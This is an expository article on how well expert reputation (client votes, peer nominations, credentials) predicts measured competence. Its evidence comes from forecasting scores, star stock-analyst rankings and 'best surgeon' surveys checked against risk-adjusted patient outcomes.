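# When the reputation of expert forecasters tracks their competence

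## What counts as reputation, what counts as competence, and how the two are compared

An expert's reputation is what other people believe about how good that expert is. Competence is how good the expert's work turns out to be. People who need an expert want competence but usually see only reputation. A patient cannot grade a surgeon's technique, and pension fund trustees have trouble telling a skilled stock forecaster from a lucky one, so they often have to rely on reputation when choosing. Researchers in finance, medicine, law and political forecasting have compared experts' reputations with their measured results. Their findings conflict, partly because "reputation" covers several things and partly because some performance scores are much noisier than others.

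In philosophy, Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts who contradict each other, without a useful opinion of their own. Goldman distinguishes an objective expert, who holds a large stock of true beliefs about a field and can apply it to new questions, from a reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other experts' appraisals of the two, signs of bias, and past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available. A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether laypeople can reliably decide whom to believe by assessing the experts at all. Part of that dispute is about what justifies a belief, which data cannot settle, but data can show whether the experts whom people rate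 highly go on to get more things right.

### Kinds of reputation

The signals differ in who supplies them and in what that person has seen.

| Signal | Who supplies it, and from what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Client vote | People who buy or use the service, from their own dealings with the expert | Fund managers vote for the best stock analysts |
| Peer nomination | Members of the same profession, who name whom they think best, usually without reviewing a sample of work | Doctors name the best doctors in their city |
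| Peer rating of observed work | Colleagues who have just watched or read a particular piece of work, often without knowing whose it is | Surgeons score a video of an operation |
| Fame | Journalists and the public, who seek the expert out or quote them | Television producers call the same commentator whenever a war starts |
| Credential | An institution that certifies training or competence | A medical board certifies a specialist |
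| Track record | Anyone who scores the expert's past answers or cases | A forecaster's average error over 200 old questions |

Only the track record comes from scored results. Goldman treats even a credential as a kind of stored opinion, because certifying authorities grant it once the candidate has satisfied them. But laypeople can use a track record only where they can eventually see the answers. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. Almost nobody in 2000 could say whether one would be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Laypeople can also check forecasts of elections and share prices, but a patient may never learn whether a particular operation was necessary.

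Peer nominations and peer ratings of observed work are easy to confuse, because both involve professionals judging other professionals. In a rating of observed work, the judge assesses a specific piece of work. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded between 2011 and 2015. Forecasters read other participants' written reasoning, without seeing the accompanying probability forecast, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5.

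In the workshops reported in *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), by contrast, 123 life scientists and health professionals scored one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would do on a coming test. In some workshops, most participants were strangers and had heard only a self-introduction of about a minute from each person. The scores still correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of themselves, and in every workshop they rose with years of experience. So a group can agree closely about who its best members are after seeing almost none of their work.

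Counting endorsements brings a further difficulty. Goldman works through the probabilities for two experts who hold the same belief, and the reasoning carries over to nominations. Let H be the claim that a surgeon is good, and suppose doctor X has already endorsed the surgeon. An endorsement from doctor Y adds evidence only if

P(Y endorses | X endorses, H true) > P(Y endorses | X endorses, H false).

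If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's vote adds no evidence to X's. A hundred nominations from doctors repeating what they heard in the corridor therefore provide roughly as much evidence as one.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasting offers the cleanest measure of competence because the forecaster commits to a probability and the event then either happens or does not. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is narrower and measures how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

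The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its modern form, the score for a forecast f is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1. Some later work, such as *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), keeps the 0-to-2 scale, so a score of 0.3 in one study may equal 0.15 in another.

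Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game, and the algebra bears this out. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term disappears when the forecaster states exactly p, so honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. With p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the question, so even a skilled forecaster cannot avoid it.

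Calibration alone is a weak test. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain fell only about half the time when forecasters gave it a chance of 80% or more. They were overconfident, but could have corrected this by adjusting their scale. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is almost perfectly calibrated, yet these forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are those near 0 or 100%, provided they are right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) similarly argues that calibration can penalise useful forecasting, and adds that the Brier score gives too much weight to questions with a high base rate.

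### Professions that issue no forecasts

Surgeons and trial lawyers are mostly paid to operate and to win cases, and few of them record probabilities. Their results measure competence at that work rather than at forecasting, so surgical data can't show whether a well-regarded doctor gives well-calibrated odds. Deciding whom to operate on or which case to settle does involve a forecast, but the outcome also depends on manual skill, the rest of the team and the facts of the case. Studies of these results can still show whether clients and colleagues recognise skill at all in fields where somebody eventually counts the results.

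Surgeons' raw results can't be compared fairly because their patients differ. A risk-adjusted outcome compares the actual result with the result expected given the difficulty of the cases. Statisticians use the records of many patients to estimate how the risk of death or complications depends on age, illness and type of operation. They add up the estimated risks of one surgeon's patients to get an expected total, then compare the actual total with it. *Hospital versus individual surgeon's performance in laparoscopic hysterectomy* made this kind of comparison for the surgeons of one hospital. One surgeon used 2,267 more minutes of operating time than expected over the study, but faster colleagues made up the difference and the hospital's overall figures looked good. A patient who chose the hospital for its reputation could still have been operated on by the slow surgeon.

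### Why the performance has to come later

Predictive validity is the correlation between a signal, such as reputation, and performance measured afterwards. The performance has to be measured afterwards because people award reputations partly for results they have already seen, and luck affects those results.

Suppose an expert's measured score in year 1 is X₁ = S + e₁ and in year 2 is X₂ = S + e₂. S is lasting skill, and the e's are luck, unrelated to skill and to each other. Call the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill the reliability, R:

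R = Var(S) / Var(X) = Var(S) / [Var(S) + Var(e)].

If luck varies as much in one year as in the other, the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is also R, so reliability describes how closely people's scores repeat from one measurement to the next. Voters with no insight who copied last year's league table would produce votes that correlate perfectly with last year's results but only at R with next year's. If R is 0.25, the correlation would fall from 1 to 0.25, and a researcher who compared the votes only with last year's results would miss this drop.

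### The square-root ceiling

Voters who knew everyone's skill exactly would beat the copiers, though by less than one might hope. The correlation between S and X₂ is

Var(S) / [SD(S) × SD(X)] = SD(S) / SD(X) = √R.

With R = 0.25, a reputation that merely copies past results will correlate at 0.25 with later results, and one that tracks true skill perfectly will reach the ceiling of 0.5. More generally, a reputation that correlates at v with true skill will correlate at v√R with later results, as long as it is unrelated to the luck in those results. A weak correlation may therefore mean that reputation tracks skill poorly or that the results are a noisy measure of skill.

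Dividing the observed correlation by √R gives an estimate of v. The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904, according to Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*. Schumacker writes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that it is used to distinguish a correlation that is low because of measurement error from one that is low because the two things are unrelated. The correction does not improve the measurements, and it requires a value for R. Nieser and Sox-Harris caution in *Differentiating quality of care across health care providers* that different methods for calculating reliability can give different results.

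How low does R get in practice? John Adams's 2009 tutorial for the research organisation RAND, *The Reliability of Provider Profiling*, breaks it down for doctors as

R = (variance between doctors) / (variance between doctors + error variance of one case / n),

where n is the number of cases. If 20 cases give a reliability of 0.25, then 180 cases give 0.75 and lift the ceiling from 0.5 to about 0.87. The formula also shows that R belongs to a group of people as much as to a test. Among doctors who are all about equally good, even a careful measure has little to find. Adams simulated what low reliability does to rankings. At R = 0.25, a cut-off meant to pick out the top quarter of doctors misses 51.8% of those who truly belong there. At 0.9 it still misses 16.3%.

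Surgeons' outcomes are often near the bottom of that range. The review *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites an analysis by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 physicians in 51 Illinois hospitals, which found a median reliability of 0.1. At that reliability, the ceiling on the correlation with reputation is about 0.32. Deaths are especially uninformative because they are rare. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined published figures for British surgeons, who had done a median of 55 colon cancer operations over three years. With that many cases, a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate had about a 20% chance of standing out. A thyroid surgeon whose patients died at five times the national rate would probably not stand out even over a whole career.

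Competence is easier to measure over longer periods. *Value of individual surgeon performance metrics as quality assurance measures* found that surgeons' yearly operative death rates in one cancer network varied fivefold, but their rates over three years differed by only 1.5 percentage points.

Reputations can be steadier than the outcomes they are supposed to predict. In *Understanding high and low patient experience scores in primary care*, differences between doctors explained only 6.4% of the variation in individual patients' scores for communication, but averaging over about 27 patients was enough for a reliability of 0.7. Similarly, a client vote can give consistent results from year to year, but this shows only that clients keep liking the same people.

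Forecasters show the same gap between one case and many. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.13 with the accuracy of single forecasts in the next, and at 0.70 with the next season's overall score. (The overall score also rewarded answering more questions, so some of the 0.70 may reflect steady habits of participation.)

The results of the six workshops run by Burgman and colleagues could mean that reputation is useless as a guide to skill, or that it is moderately good but was checked with an imprecise test. Burgman and colleagues concluded that peer regard is a poor guide to performance, and none of their correlations between regard and accuracy was statistically significant. But each group had only 13 to 25 people, who answered 5 to 10 questions each. After discussion, the more highly regarded experts came closer to the truth in five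 of the six workshops, and the simple average of the six correlations is about 0.21 in their favour. If such a short test had a reliability of 0.25, which is only a guess, 0.21 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.42 with real skill.

### Harder cases for better names

Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but more data corrects this. It is a worse problem when forecasters are judged on unequal cases, because this can reverse a correlation however much data there is.

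Referring doctors may send the sickest patients to the surgeon they admire most. Suppose, with invented figures, that 24 of this surgeon's 300 high-risk patients die, and 1 of 100 low-risk patients. For a less admired colleague, 10 of 100 high-risk patients die, and 6 of 300 low-risk patients. The admired surgeon has a lower death rate in both groups (8% against 10%, and 1% against 2%) but a higher rate overall (6.25% against 4%), because more of the admired surgeon's patients are high-risk. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing each surgeon's deaths with the number expected if both surgeons had the same death rate in each risk group. Using their pooled rates, the admired surgeon had 25 deaths against about 27 expected, and the colleague had 16 against about 14.

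Risk adjustment can correct only for risks that somebody recorded. If a doctor refers a patient to the better surgeon because of a frailty that isn't in the chart, the adjusted figures still understate that surgeon's skill. The bias can also run the other way, since a famous expert may attract easier cases, richer clients or more capable assistants. Adams points out that a measure can be highly reliable and still reflect which patients go to which doctor.

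Forecasters' scores also depend on which questions they answer, because even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on an event with probability p. A perfect forecaster who answers coin-flip questions therefore averages 0.25, which is worse than the 0.05 an ordinary forecaster can average on near-certainties. Tournament organisers can set everyone the same questions or correct for differences in difficulty. Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts that other people had made just before it. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* standardises scores separately for each question and day. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Budescu, Lewis and colleagues estimate skill and question difficulty together, and they found that their estimates from three years of data improved the prediction of forecasters' scores in the fourth.

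When two groups have answered none of the same questions, comparing them depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, uses a difficulty-adjusted score. Epoch AI describes it as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024. The AI systems now answer different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives this as a reason for caution about the rankings. The point is correct, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the result.

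## Client votes for stock analysts

Stock analysts avoid much of the problem of unequal cases, because several of them usually forecast the same company's earnings and the company later publishes the actual figure. They work for brokerage firms and investment banks and write for fund managers, who invest other people's money. They mainly forecast companies' earnings per share and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell the stock. The earnings forecasts are single figures without probabilities, so researchers can measure accuracy but not calibration. Every year the fund managers vote on which analysts are best. Few other professions have thousands of members with both a formal client vote and a track record that outsiders can score.

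### How the vote works

The US trade magazine *Institutional Investor* polls fund managers and their in-house analysts each spring and publishes its All-America Research Team in October. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) describes the rules. Voters must actively manage money for institutional clients and work for a firm whose assets exceed an undisclosed minimum. Brokerage firms may send the magazine lists of their clients before the poll, which probably helps brokerages with many clients. Voters rank analysts within each of about 60 industries.

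The magazine gives more weight to votes from bigger investors. A first-place vote from the largest class of investor earns an analyst 24 points, and a fourth-place vote from the smallest class earns 1. A firm gains nothing by sending more voters, because the magazine splits the firm's weight among them. If two people at one of the largest firms both put the same analyst first, each contributes 12 points. The top three scorers in an industry take first, second and third place, and others within 35% of the third-place score become runners-up. Jung and colleagues count only the top three as stars. Fang and Yasuda (2013), in *Are Stars’ Opinions Worth More?*, also count the runners-up, which makes about 8% of analysts stars. In 2006 senior analysts averaged more than half a million dollars in cash pay, and stars averaged more than $1.4 million.

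The magazine asks voters to judge stock picking, earnings forecasts, written reports and overall service, but voters say they care most about industry knowledge, professionalism, accessibility and access to company management. According to Fang and Yasuda, responsiveness ranks high, while forecast accuracy and stock picking usually come near the bottom of a dozen or so criteria. A fund manager may have good reasons to value an analyst who answers the phone and can arrange a meeting with a chief executive. So even if the vote failed to predict accuracy, clients could still be good judges of what they are paying for.

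Accuracy has some influence on the vote. Fang and Yasuda modelled who won using traits that anyone could observe the year before. Analysts were less likely to win if their forecast errors were larger, and more likely to win if they updated their forecasts often, covered many stocks, had long experience or worked for a prestigious bank. Together these traits explained only about a quarter of the variation in who won. The same analysts also tend to win from year to year. About 70% of those in first or second place kept a top-two place the next year and only 6% fell off the list, while 98% of analysts without a title still had none.

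### The dispute over stars' later performance

The argument goes back to Stickel's *Reputation and Performance among Security Analysts* (1992), which found that analysts whom clients had voted onto the team went on to forecast earnings more accurately than others. Most later researchers agree that stars forecast earnings better, but they disagree much more about recommendations. Leone and Wu (2007) used data from 1991 to 2000 to study how share prices moved just after a recommendation. According to Fang and Yasuda's literature review, Leone and Wu found that stars had an advantage before they won the title and kept it afterwards, and attributed it to ability rather than luck.

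Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, used data from 1993 to 2005 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling the rankings largely "popularity contests". In their analysis, the vote depended most on factors that mainly reflect how well known an analyst is. In the year after winning, the magazine's stars did not differ significantly from nonstars in their recommendations or earnings forecasts.

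Fang and Yasuda then examined 392,711 recommendations made between October 1993 and December 2009. They calculated what an investor would have earned by putting a dollar into every new recommendation and holding it for 30 days, with one portfolio for stars and another for everyone else. Raw returns would mislead, because a portfolio of risky stocks goes up more in good years. Fang and Yasuda therefore estimated each portfolio's alpha, the return left over after allowing for its risk. In the simplest version,

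R_p − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε,

where R_p is the portfolio's return, R_f the return on a riskless investment, R_m the return on the whole market, β the portfolio's sensitivity to the market and ε noise. Fuller versions also allow for returns that are typical of small companies, cheap companies, recent winners and technology stocks.

In the fullest version, buy recommendations had an alpha of 2.81% a month for stars and 2.23% for nonstars. The difference of 0.58 percentage points, often quoted as 0.6%, is calculated as if the investor trades at the close of the day before the analyst publishes. When Fang and Yasuda delayed the trade by one day, most of the difference disappeared.

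| Stars' monthly advantage over nonstars, in percentage points | Trading the day before publication | Trading at the close on the day of publication |
|---|---|---|
| All stars, buys | 0.58 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| First and second place only, buys | 0.69 | 0.33 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| All stars, sells | 0.56 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| First and second place only, sells | 0.59 | 0.00 (not significant) |

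The figures in the left-hand column may be realistic for large institutions, which often hear from analysts before a report comes out and cast most of the weighted votes. For them, the stars' advice may be worth about 0.6% a month more than other analysts' advice. An ordinary investor who reads the published list could expect about half that, and only by following the buy recommendations of first- and second-placed analysts. The statistical evidence for even this smaller advantage is weak, and it was not significant under one of the four risk adjustments that Fang and Yasuda tried. Clients may also vote for analysts because they call before publishing, rather than for the quality of their advice.

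### How the choice of yardstick changes the answer

An earnings forecast is the easiest of these products to score, because the company eventually reports its actual earnings. A recommendation depends more on judgment, and an analyst may issue a favorable one to stay on good terms with the company's managers. An analyst who forecasts carefully could therefore still make careless recommendations, so a client vote might reflect the quality of only one of the two.

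The immediate price reaction to a recommendation can also mislead researchers, because investors may react to the name on the report. Chen and Lu (2020), in *Stale Information in the Spotlight*, studied *New Fortune* magazine's annual award for the best analysts in China, which also rests on votes weighted by the size of the voter's fund. They looked at stocks that analysts had recommended during the month before the announcement. In the first two trading days after it, stocks recommended by narrow winners rose 0.66 percentage points more than those recommended by narrow losers, although the winners had published nothing new about them. The difference disappeared within 20 trading days. A researcher who measured only the first two days would have credited the winners with skill. The effect may be smaller on Wall Street, because China had many more amateur investors than the US and restricted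 bets on falling prices.

Emery and Li avoided this by scoring each analyst's recommendations with an information ratio. Over a calendar year, they compared the daily returns on an analyst's recommendations with an index of the analyst's industry, then divided the average outperformance by its statistical uncertainty. This rewards steadiness as well as profit. Suppose one analyst's recommendations beat the index by 1% with an uncertainty of 0.8%, and another's by 0.5% with an uncertainty of 0.25%. The first analyst made clients more money but scores 1.25, while the second scores 2. Fang and Yasuda object that the ratio penalizes volatile recommendations even when their average return is higher.

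One analyst's results over a year also depend a lot on luck. Much of that luck averages out in Fang and Yasuda's portfolios, which pool hundreds of analysts over 16 years. So Emery and Li could have found no significant difference even if there is a modest real advantage that shows up only in large groups. Their result is closer to what a client faces when choosing one analyst for one year.

### Skill, luck, influence or access

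Even if star analysts do perform better, the reason might not be skill. An analyst could win the title through a lucky year and then do well because of it, either because investors follow the star's advice and push prices in the predicted direction, or because executives become more willing to talk to the star. Fang and Yasuda tested each possibility.

If the stars had only been lucky, their advantage should have faded after the vote, but it did not. If the advantage came from their influence on investors, prices should have drifted back once the excitement passed. Fang and Yasuda followed the stocks for a further 11 months and found no significant difference between stars' and nonstars' recommendations, so the early gains had not reversed. Stickel had found such a reversal within 30 days in data from 1988 to 1991, but that sample had only about 400 buys and 400 sells from first-ranked stars.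 Fang and Yasuda had about 8,000 of each from analysts in the top two places.

Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000, stopped companies from giving favoured analysts important information in private. If star analysts' advantage had depended on this access, the rule should have hurt them more than other analysts. Their monthly advantage on buy recommendations was 0.48 points before the rule and 0.46 in the two years after it.

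Fang and Yasuda also found that analysts who were about to be voted stars were already ahead by 0.69 points a month on buy recommendations in the year before the vote. They argue that influence and access could not explain this, since both come with the title. This argument is weakened by the fact that only about 15% of stars in an average year were winning for the first time, so most of the "pre-election" record probably belongs to analysts who already held the title and its advantages.

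A better sign that clients notice something comes from Fang and Yasuda's comparison of stars with nonstars who had looked equally likely to win, given their past accuracy, experience, workload and employer. The stars' buy recommendations still earned 0.44 percentage points a month more, but their sell recommendations had no significant advantage. These figures again assume trading before publication. Voters seem to have known something about analysts' stock picking that was not in the public record.

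The stars' advantage also depended on who was in the profession. In 2002 and 2003, after scandals over biased research, US regulators forced brokers to disclose their mix of buy and sell ratings and fined large banks $1.4 billion. Analysts' pay fell and many left. The buy recommendations of top-ranked stars who quit had returned 2.92% a month, against 2.27% for top-ranked stars in general. From 2003 to 2009, analysts ranked first and second no longer had a significant advantage over nonstars, and stars as a group had no significant advantage on sells. Third-placed analysts and runners-up did better on buys than before, which kept the overall average up. Clients can vote only for analysts who are still in the profession, and the best may have moved to hedge funds.

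Analysts have limited time and prefer to follow companies they expect to do well, so their choice of companies reveals something about their beliefs. In *Can star analysts make superior coverage decisions in poor information environment?*, Jin, Mazouz and colleagues (2023) measured how much more attention analysts gave each Chinese company than its size, trading volume and past returns would predict. Extra attention from stars predicted higher returns the next month, even after allowing for the attention of nonstars. Extra attention from nonstars did not predict higher returns after allowing for the attention of stars, apparently because nonstars were following the stars' choices. Stars also chose better in US data. This supports the view that stars as a group have skill, although it does not help a client tell one star from another.

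### How little an analyst's accuracy repeats

Client votes can't predict analysts' accuracy well if that accuracy hardly persists. Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004) measured how much it persists in *Are all analysts equal?*, using US earnings forecasts from 1984 to 2002. They took each analyst's latest forecast as of six months before the end of a company's financial year, when much was still uncertain, and ranked its accuracy against that of everyone else covering the company. Each forecast received a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), equal to the share of rivals the analyst beat. They then averaged each analyst's scores across companies.

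The correlation between an analyst's accuracy score in one year and the next was 0.079, and for forecasts of a single company it was 0.038. If skill is stable, 0.079 is also the reliability of a year's score, so even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with that score at only √0.079, or about 0.28. Clients say they care more about other things than accuracy, so a correlation of 0.5 between their votes and true forecasting skill would be high. Even then, the votes would correlate at only about 0.14 with the next year's accuracy.

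More years of data are of limited help, because at this reliability an average would need about 12 years of scores to be half skill and half luck, and the median analyst lasted about four. Skill may also change over time. If it were stable, averaging three years of scores should have raised the correlation with the following year to about 0.13, but Chan and colleagues found 0.090. Another possible explanation is that analysts who last long enough to have three years of scores are more alike. If skill does change, the ceiling is somewhat below 0.28 even for voters who know each analyst's present skill exactly.

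In Chan and colleagues' data, among analysts in the top quarter on past accuracy who were still forecasting a year later, about 28% finished in the top quarter again and 21% in the bottom one. Chance would have given about 23% for each. Bad records repeated slightly more often, with 30% of the bottom quarter staying there. Poor forecasters were also more likely to disappear from the data. But the two groups' later errors were nearly the same size. The previously best quarter missed earnings by a median of 14.5 cents a share, and the previously worst by 14.9 cents.

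Against this background, the stars did fairly well. Chan and colleagues followed *Institutional Investor*'s stars from 1993 to 2001 and found that their accuracy score in the year after selection averaged 0.531 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.503 for other analysts of the same companies. This means that a star beat about 53% of rivals on average. The stars' median error was smaller as a percentage of earnings (10.1% against 10.9%) but slightly larger in cents per share (16.8 against 16.6). After adjusting for past accuracy, experience and employer, Chan and colleagues estimated the stars' advantage in score at 0.026. The advantage of working for a large brokerage firm was slightly larger, at 0.032.

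### Votes against computed rankings

If clients vote partly on service, a ranking based only on results should identify better forecasters than their votes do. Companies such as StarMine sell such assessments to investors, and *The Wall Street Journal* used to publish an annual list of analysts chosen for the performance of their recommendations and the accuracy of their forecasts. Chan and colleagues also made their own simple ranking, the top tenth of analysts by accuracy in the current year.

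The analysts in that top tenth had an average score of 0.95 in the year used to select them, but only 0.519 the next year, slightly below the 0.531 of the stars whom clients had chosen. Almost all of the top tenth's apparent superiority had been luck, as one would expect with a year-to-year correlation of 0.079. Clients have usually dealt with an analyst for longer than a year and have read the reasoning behind the forecasts, which may be why choosing analysts by client votes worked slightly better than choosing them by the previous year's scores. Clients also tend to vote for analysts at large firms, who forecast somewhat better anyway.

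The *Journal*'s list did no better than the vote. Its stars were 0.019 more accurate than other analysts after the same adjustments, and their typical error in cents was about the same as everyone else's. Emery and Li found that recommendation performance was the only significant factor in whether a *Journal* star made the list again. Yet stars' recommendations did significantly worse than nonstars' in the year after they were named. So choosing analysts strictly by a short run of good results can be less useful than asking clients, at least when results are this noisy. These findings don't show that votes beat a long track record. Chan and colleagues found that three-year averages predicted later accuracy a little better than single years did, but they did not compare the vote alone with a longer record.

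### What winning does to the winner

The award might also change the analysts who win it. Jung and colleagues tested this by comparing analysts who finished third in their industry, and so became stars, with those who finished fourth. Between 2001 and 2014 the median gap between them was only about 1.3 points, on a scale where first place averaged about 20. Analysts don't know their own scores or the cut-off in advance, so they can't aim to land just above it. The two groups had also forecast similarly before the vote. When two analysts' scores are very close, it is almost a matter of chance which one gets the title, so later differences between them probably come from the title.

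Jung and colleagues found that the new stars' forecasts became more optimistic than those of analysts who had narrowly missed the title, by 7 to 17 cents a share depending on the method. The stars also became bolder, moving 18 to 24 points further out on a scale from 0 to 100 that ranks analysts by how far they stray from the average forecast for a company. Stock prices reacted more strongly when the stars changed a forecast, and the stars took on more new stocks. Jung and colleagues think the title emboldened them, perhaps because being conspicuously wrong does less harm to a star.

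The evidence that the stars became less accurate is weaker. Among analysts whose scores were very close, the stars' errors were about 10 to 12 cents larger, but most of these estimates were significant only at the 10% level. When Jung and colleagues used all third- and fourth-placed analysts, the difference was small, insignificant and in the other direction. The median error in their data was only 12 cents, while the averages were above 50 cents, so a few very large errors may account for much of the effect. If the title did make analysts less accurate, that would not contradict Chan and colleagues, because clients may choose analysts who are slightly better than average, and the title may then make them slightly worse than they would have been.

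Chen and Lu made a similar comparison in China and found no such harm. Analysts who narrowly won the *New Fortune* award were about as accurate, biased and bold in the following year as those who narrowly lost. Analysts who narrowly became finalists went on to make more accurate and less biased forecasts than those who just missed. Their employers had also given them larger teams and more accurate teammates. The finalists' advantage was limited to companies whose shares the analyst's own firm had not underwritten, which suggests that extra resources did little where the firm had a reason to flatter the company.

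Winning a place in the top three also seems to make it easier to win one again. Jung and colleagues report that 56% of third-placed analysts were in the top three the following year, compared with 37% of those who had come fourth. Some of that gap could reflect real differences, since this was a simple count and third-placed analysts had somewhat higher scores to begin with. Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere (2016) examined 15 years of rankings in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings* and found that the size of an analyst's employer was the main determinant of recognition. Analysts needed to make good recommendations to enter *Institutional Investor*'s ranking for the first time, but after that the quality of their recommendations had no bearing on whether they stayed in or reached the top.

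American voters may be somewhat more demanding. During the upheaval of 2002 and 2003, they dropped some analysts from the top two places and promoted others who had held no title. Fang and Yasuda found that the promoted analysts' buy recommendations had earned 2.94% a month before the change, compared with 1.60% for those of the dropped analysts, and that the promoted analysts stayed ahead afterwards. Each group had fewer than 50 analysts, and neither differed significantly from the other top-ranked stars. If the European pattern is more typical, an analyst's first appearance on the list is a better sign of skill than their tenth.

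## Doctors: colleagues' nominations compared with ratings of work they have watched

Fund managers have usually read the reports of the analysts they vote for, but a doctor who names the best heart surgeon in town may never have seen that surgeon operate. Peer opinion is better informed when surgeons rate recordings of one another's operations, which they can do without knowing who is operating. Researchers have compared both kinds of opinion with patients' outcomes, though in separate studies.

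### The "best" heart surgeons

Magazines and guidebooks compile lists of "best doctors" by asking other doctors for names. Hartz, Pulido and Kuhn (1997), in *Are the best coronary artery bypass surgeons identified by physician surveys?*, checked one national and five city surveys of this kind against deaths among patients who had coronary artery bypass surgery. In this operation, a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blocked artery of the heart. Using data from New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, they divided the number of patients who died by the number predicted from how ill the patients were. A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than predicted.

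The 31 surgeons named as "best" did no better than the 243 other surgeons with more than a minimal number of cases. The nominated surgeons had a ratio of 0.98 across 10,722 patients, compared with 0.96 across 74,854 patients for the others. Some of the nominated surgeons had high individual ratios, according to a press release on Newswise. The ratio varied much more with the number of operations. It was 1.34 for the surgeons who operated least and 0.87 for those with more than 400 bypass operations in three years.

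Chance could hide a small advantage but not a large one. Assuming about 3% of the patients died, the nominated surgeons' ratio is based on roughly 320 deaths, and chance alone could move it by about 0.11 in either direction. Their patients might really have been 5% or even 10% less likely to die than other surgeons' patients. A gap as large as the one between the busiest and least busy surgeons would have been obvious.

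Defenders of the nominated surgeons can reply that colleagues send these surgeons the hardest cases. The ratio already allows for recorded risks, so this reply works only if their patients were sicker than the charts showed. For the ratio to fall to the busiest surgeons' 0.87 once hidden risk was counted, their patients' risk of death would have to have been about 13% higher than predicted (0.98 / 0.87 = 1.13). It could have been. *Public reporting for coronary artery bypass graft surgery* describes continuing concerns that public ratings of this operation disagree with one another and capture the complexity of cases poorly. But the busiest surgeons probably receive difficult referrals too, and their ratio was still low. Defenders would have to explain why hidden risk concealed the skill of one group and not the other.

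A follow-up, *Prestige of training programs and experience of bypass surgeons* (1999), covered 275 bypass surgeons and 83,547 patients from 1989 to 1992. Surgeons were more likely to be on a "best doctor" list if they had more years of experience or had trained at a prestigious residency or fellowship program. Death ratios again fell as the number of operations rose, but they increased with years of experience and were no lower among surgeons from prestigious programs. So nominators seem to have favored two traits that were not associated with better survival.

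Hartz's explanation in the press release is that surveys reward doctors for their position and their ability as lecturers, researchers or administrators. In the 1999 study, surgeons of higher academic rank had higher death ratios, which supports the view that such status is a poor guide to surgical results. *Which surgeon demographic factors influence postoperative complication rates after total knee arthroplasty* examined 660 knee surgeons at highly ranked American hospitals and found that the reputation of a surgeon's residency had no significant effect on complication rates. Surgeons with 100 or fewer cases had about 2.5 times the odds of a high complication rate.

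### Hospitals known for something else

Specialists also name the top hospitals in their field for the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which ranks hospitals by combining these nominations with figures on survival, safety, nursing and patient numbers. *The role of reputation in U.S. News & World Report's rankings* (Sehgal, 2010) examined the 50 top hospitals in each of 12 specialties. Ranking them by reputation alone put the same hospital first as the full ranking in every specialty and matched 91% of its top ten. Yet reputation was almost unrelated to the objective measures of quality, with an average squared rank correlation of 0.03, or a correlation of about 0.17.

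That figure probably understates how closely reputation tracks quality across all hospitals. A hospital could reach the top 50 through its reputation or its objective scores, so one with a weak reputation needed strong scores to get in. This selection lowers the correlation within the top 50, even if reputation and quality go together across the whole country. Sehgal notes that the findings apply mainly to the order within the top 50, not necessarily to the hundreds of hospitals outside it.

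Comparing the listed hospitals with all the others avoids this problem. *Do Popular Media and Internet-Based Hospital Quality Ratings Identify Hospitals* made this comparison for 312,813 patients who had one of four heart or blood vessel operations in 2005 and 2006 under Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65. Patients at the *U.S. News* "Best Hospitals" had significantly lower odds of dying for only one of the four operations, the repair of a weakened section of the body's main artery, where their odds were 24% lower. That difference was no longer substantial once the analysis adjusted for how many operations each hospital performed. The list could still be of some use for choosing where to have that operation, because it pointed towards busy hospitals, but mainly to patients who can't find out how many operations each hospital performs.

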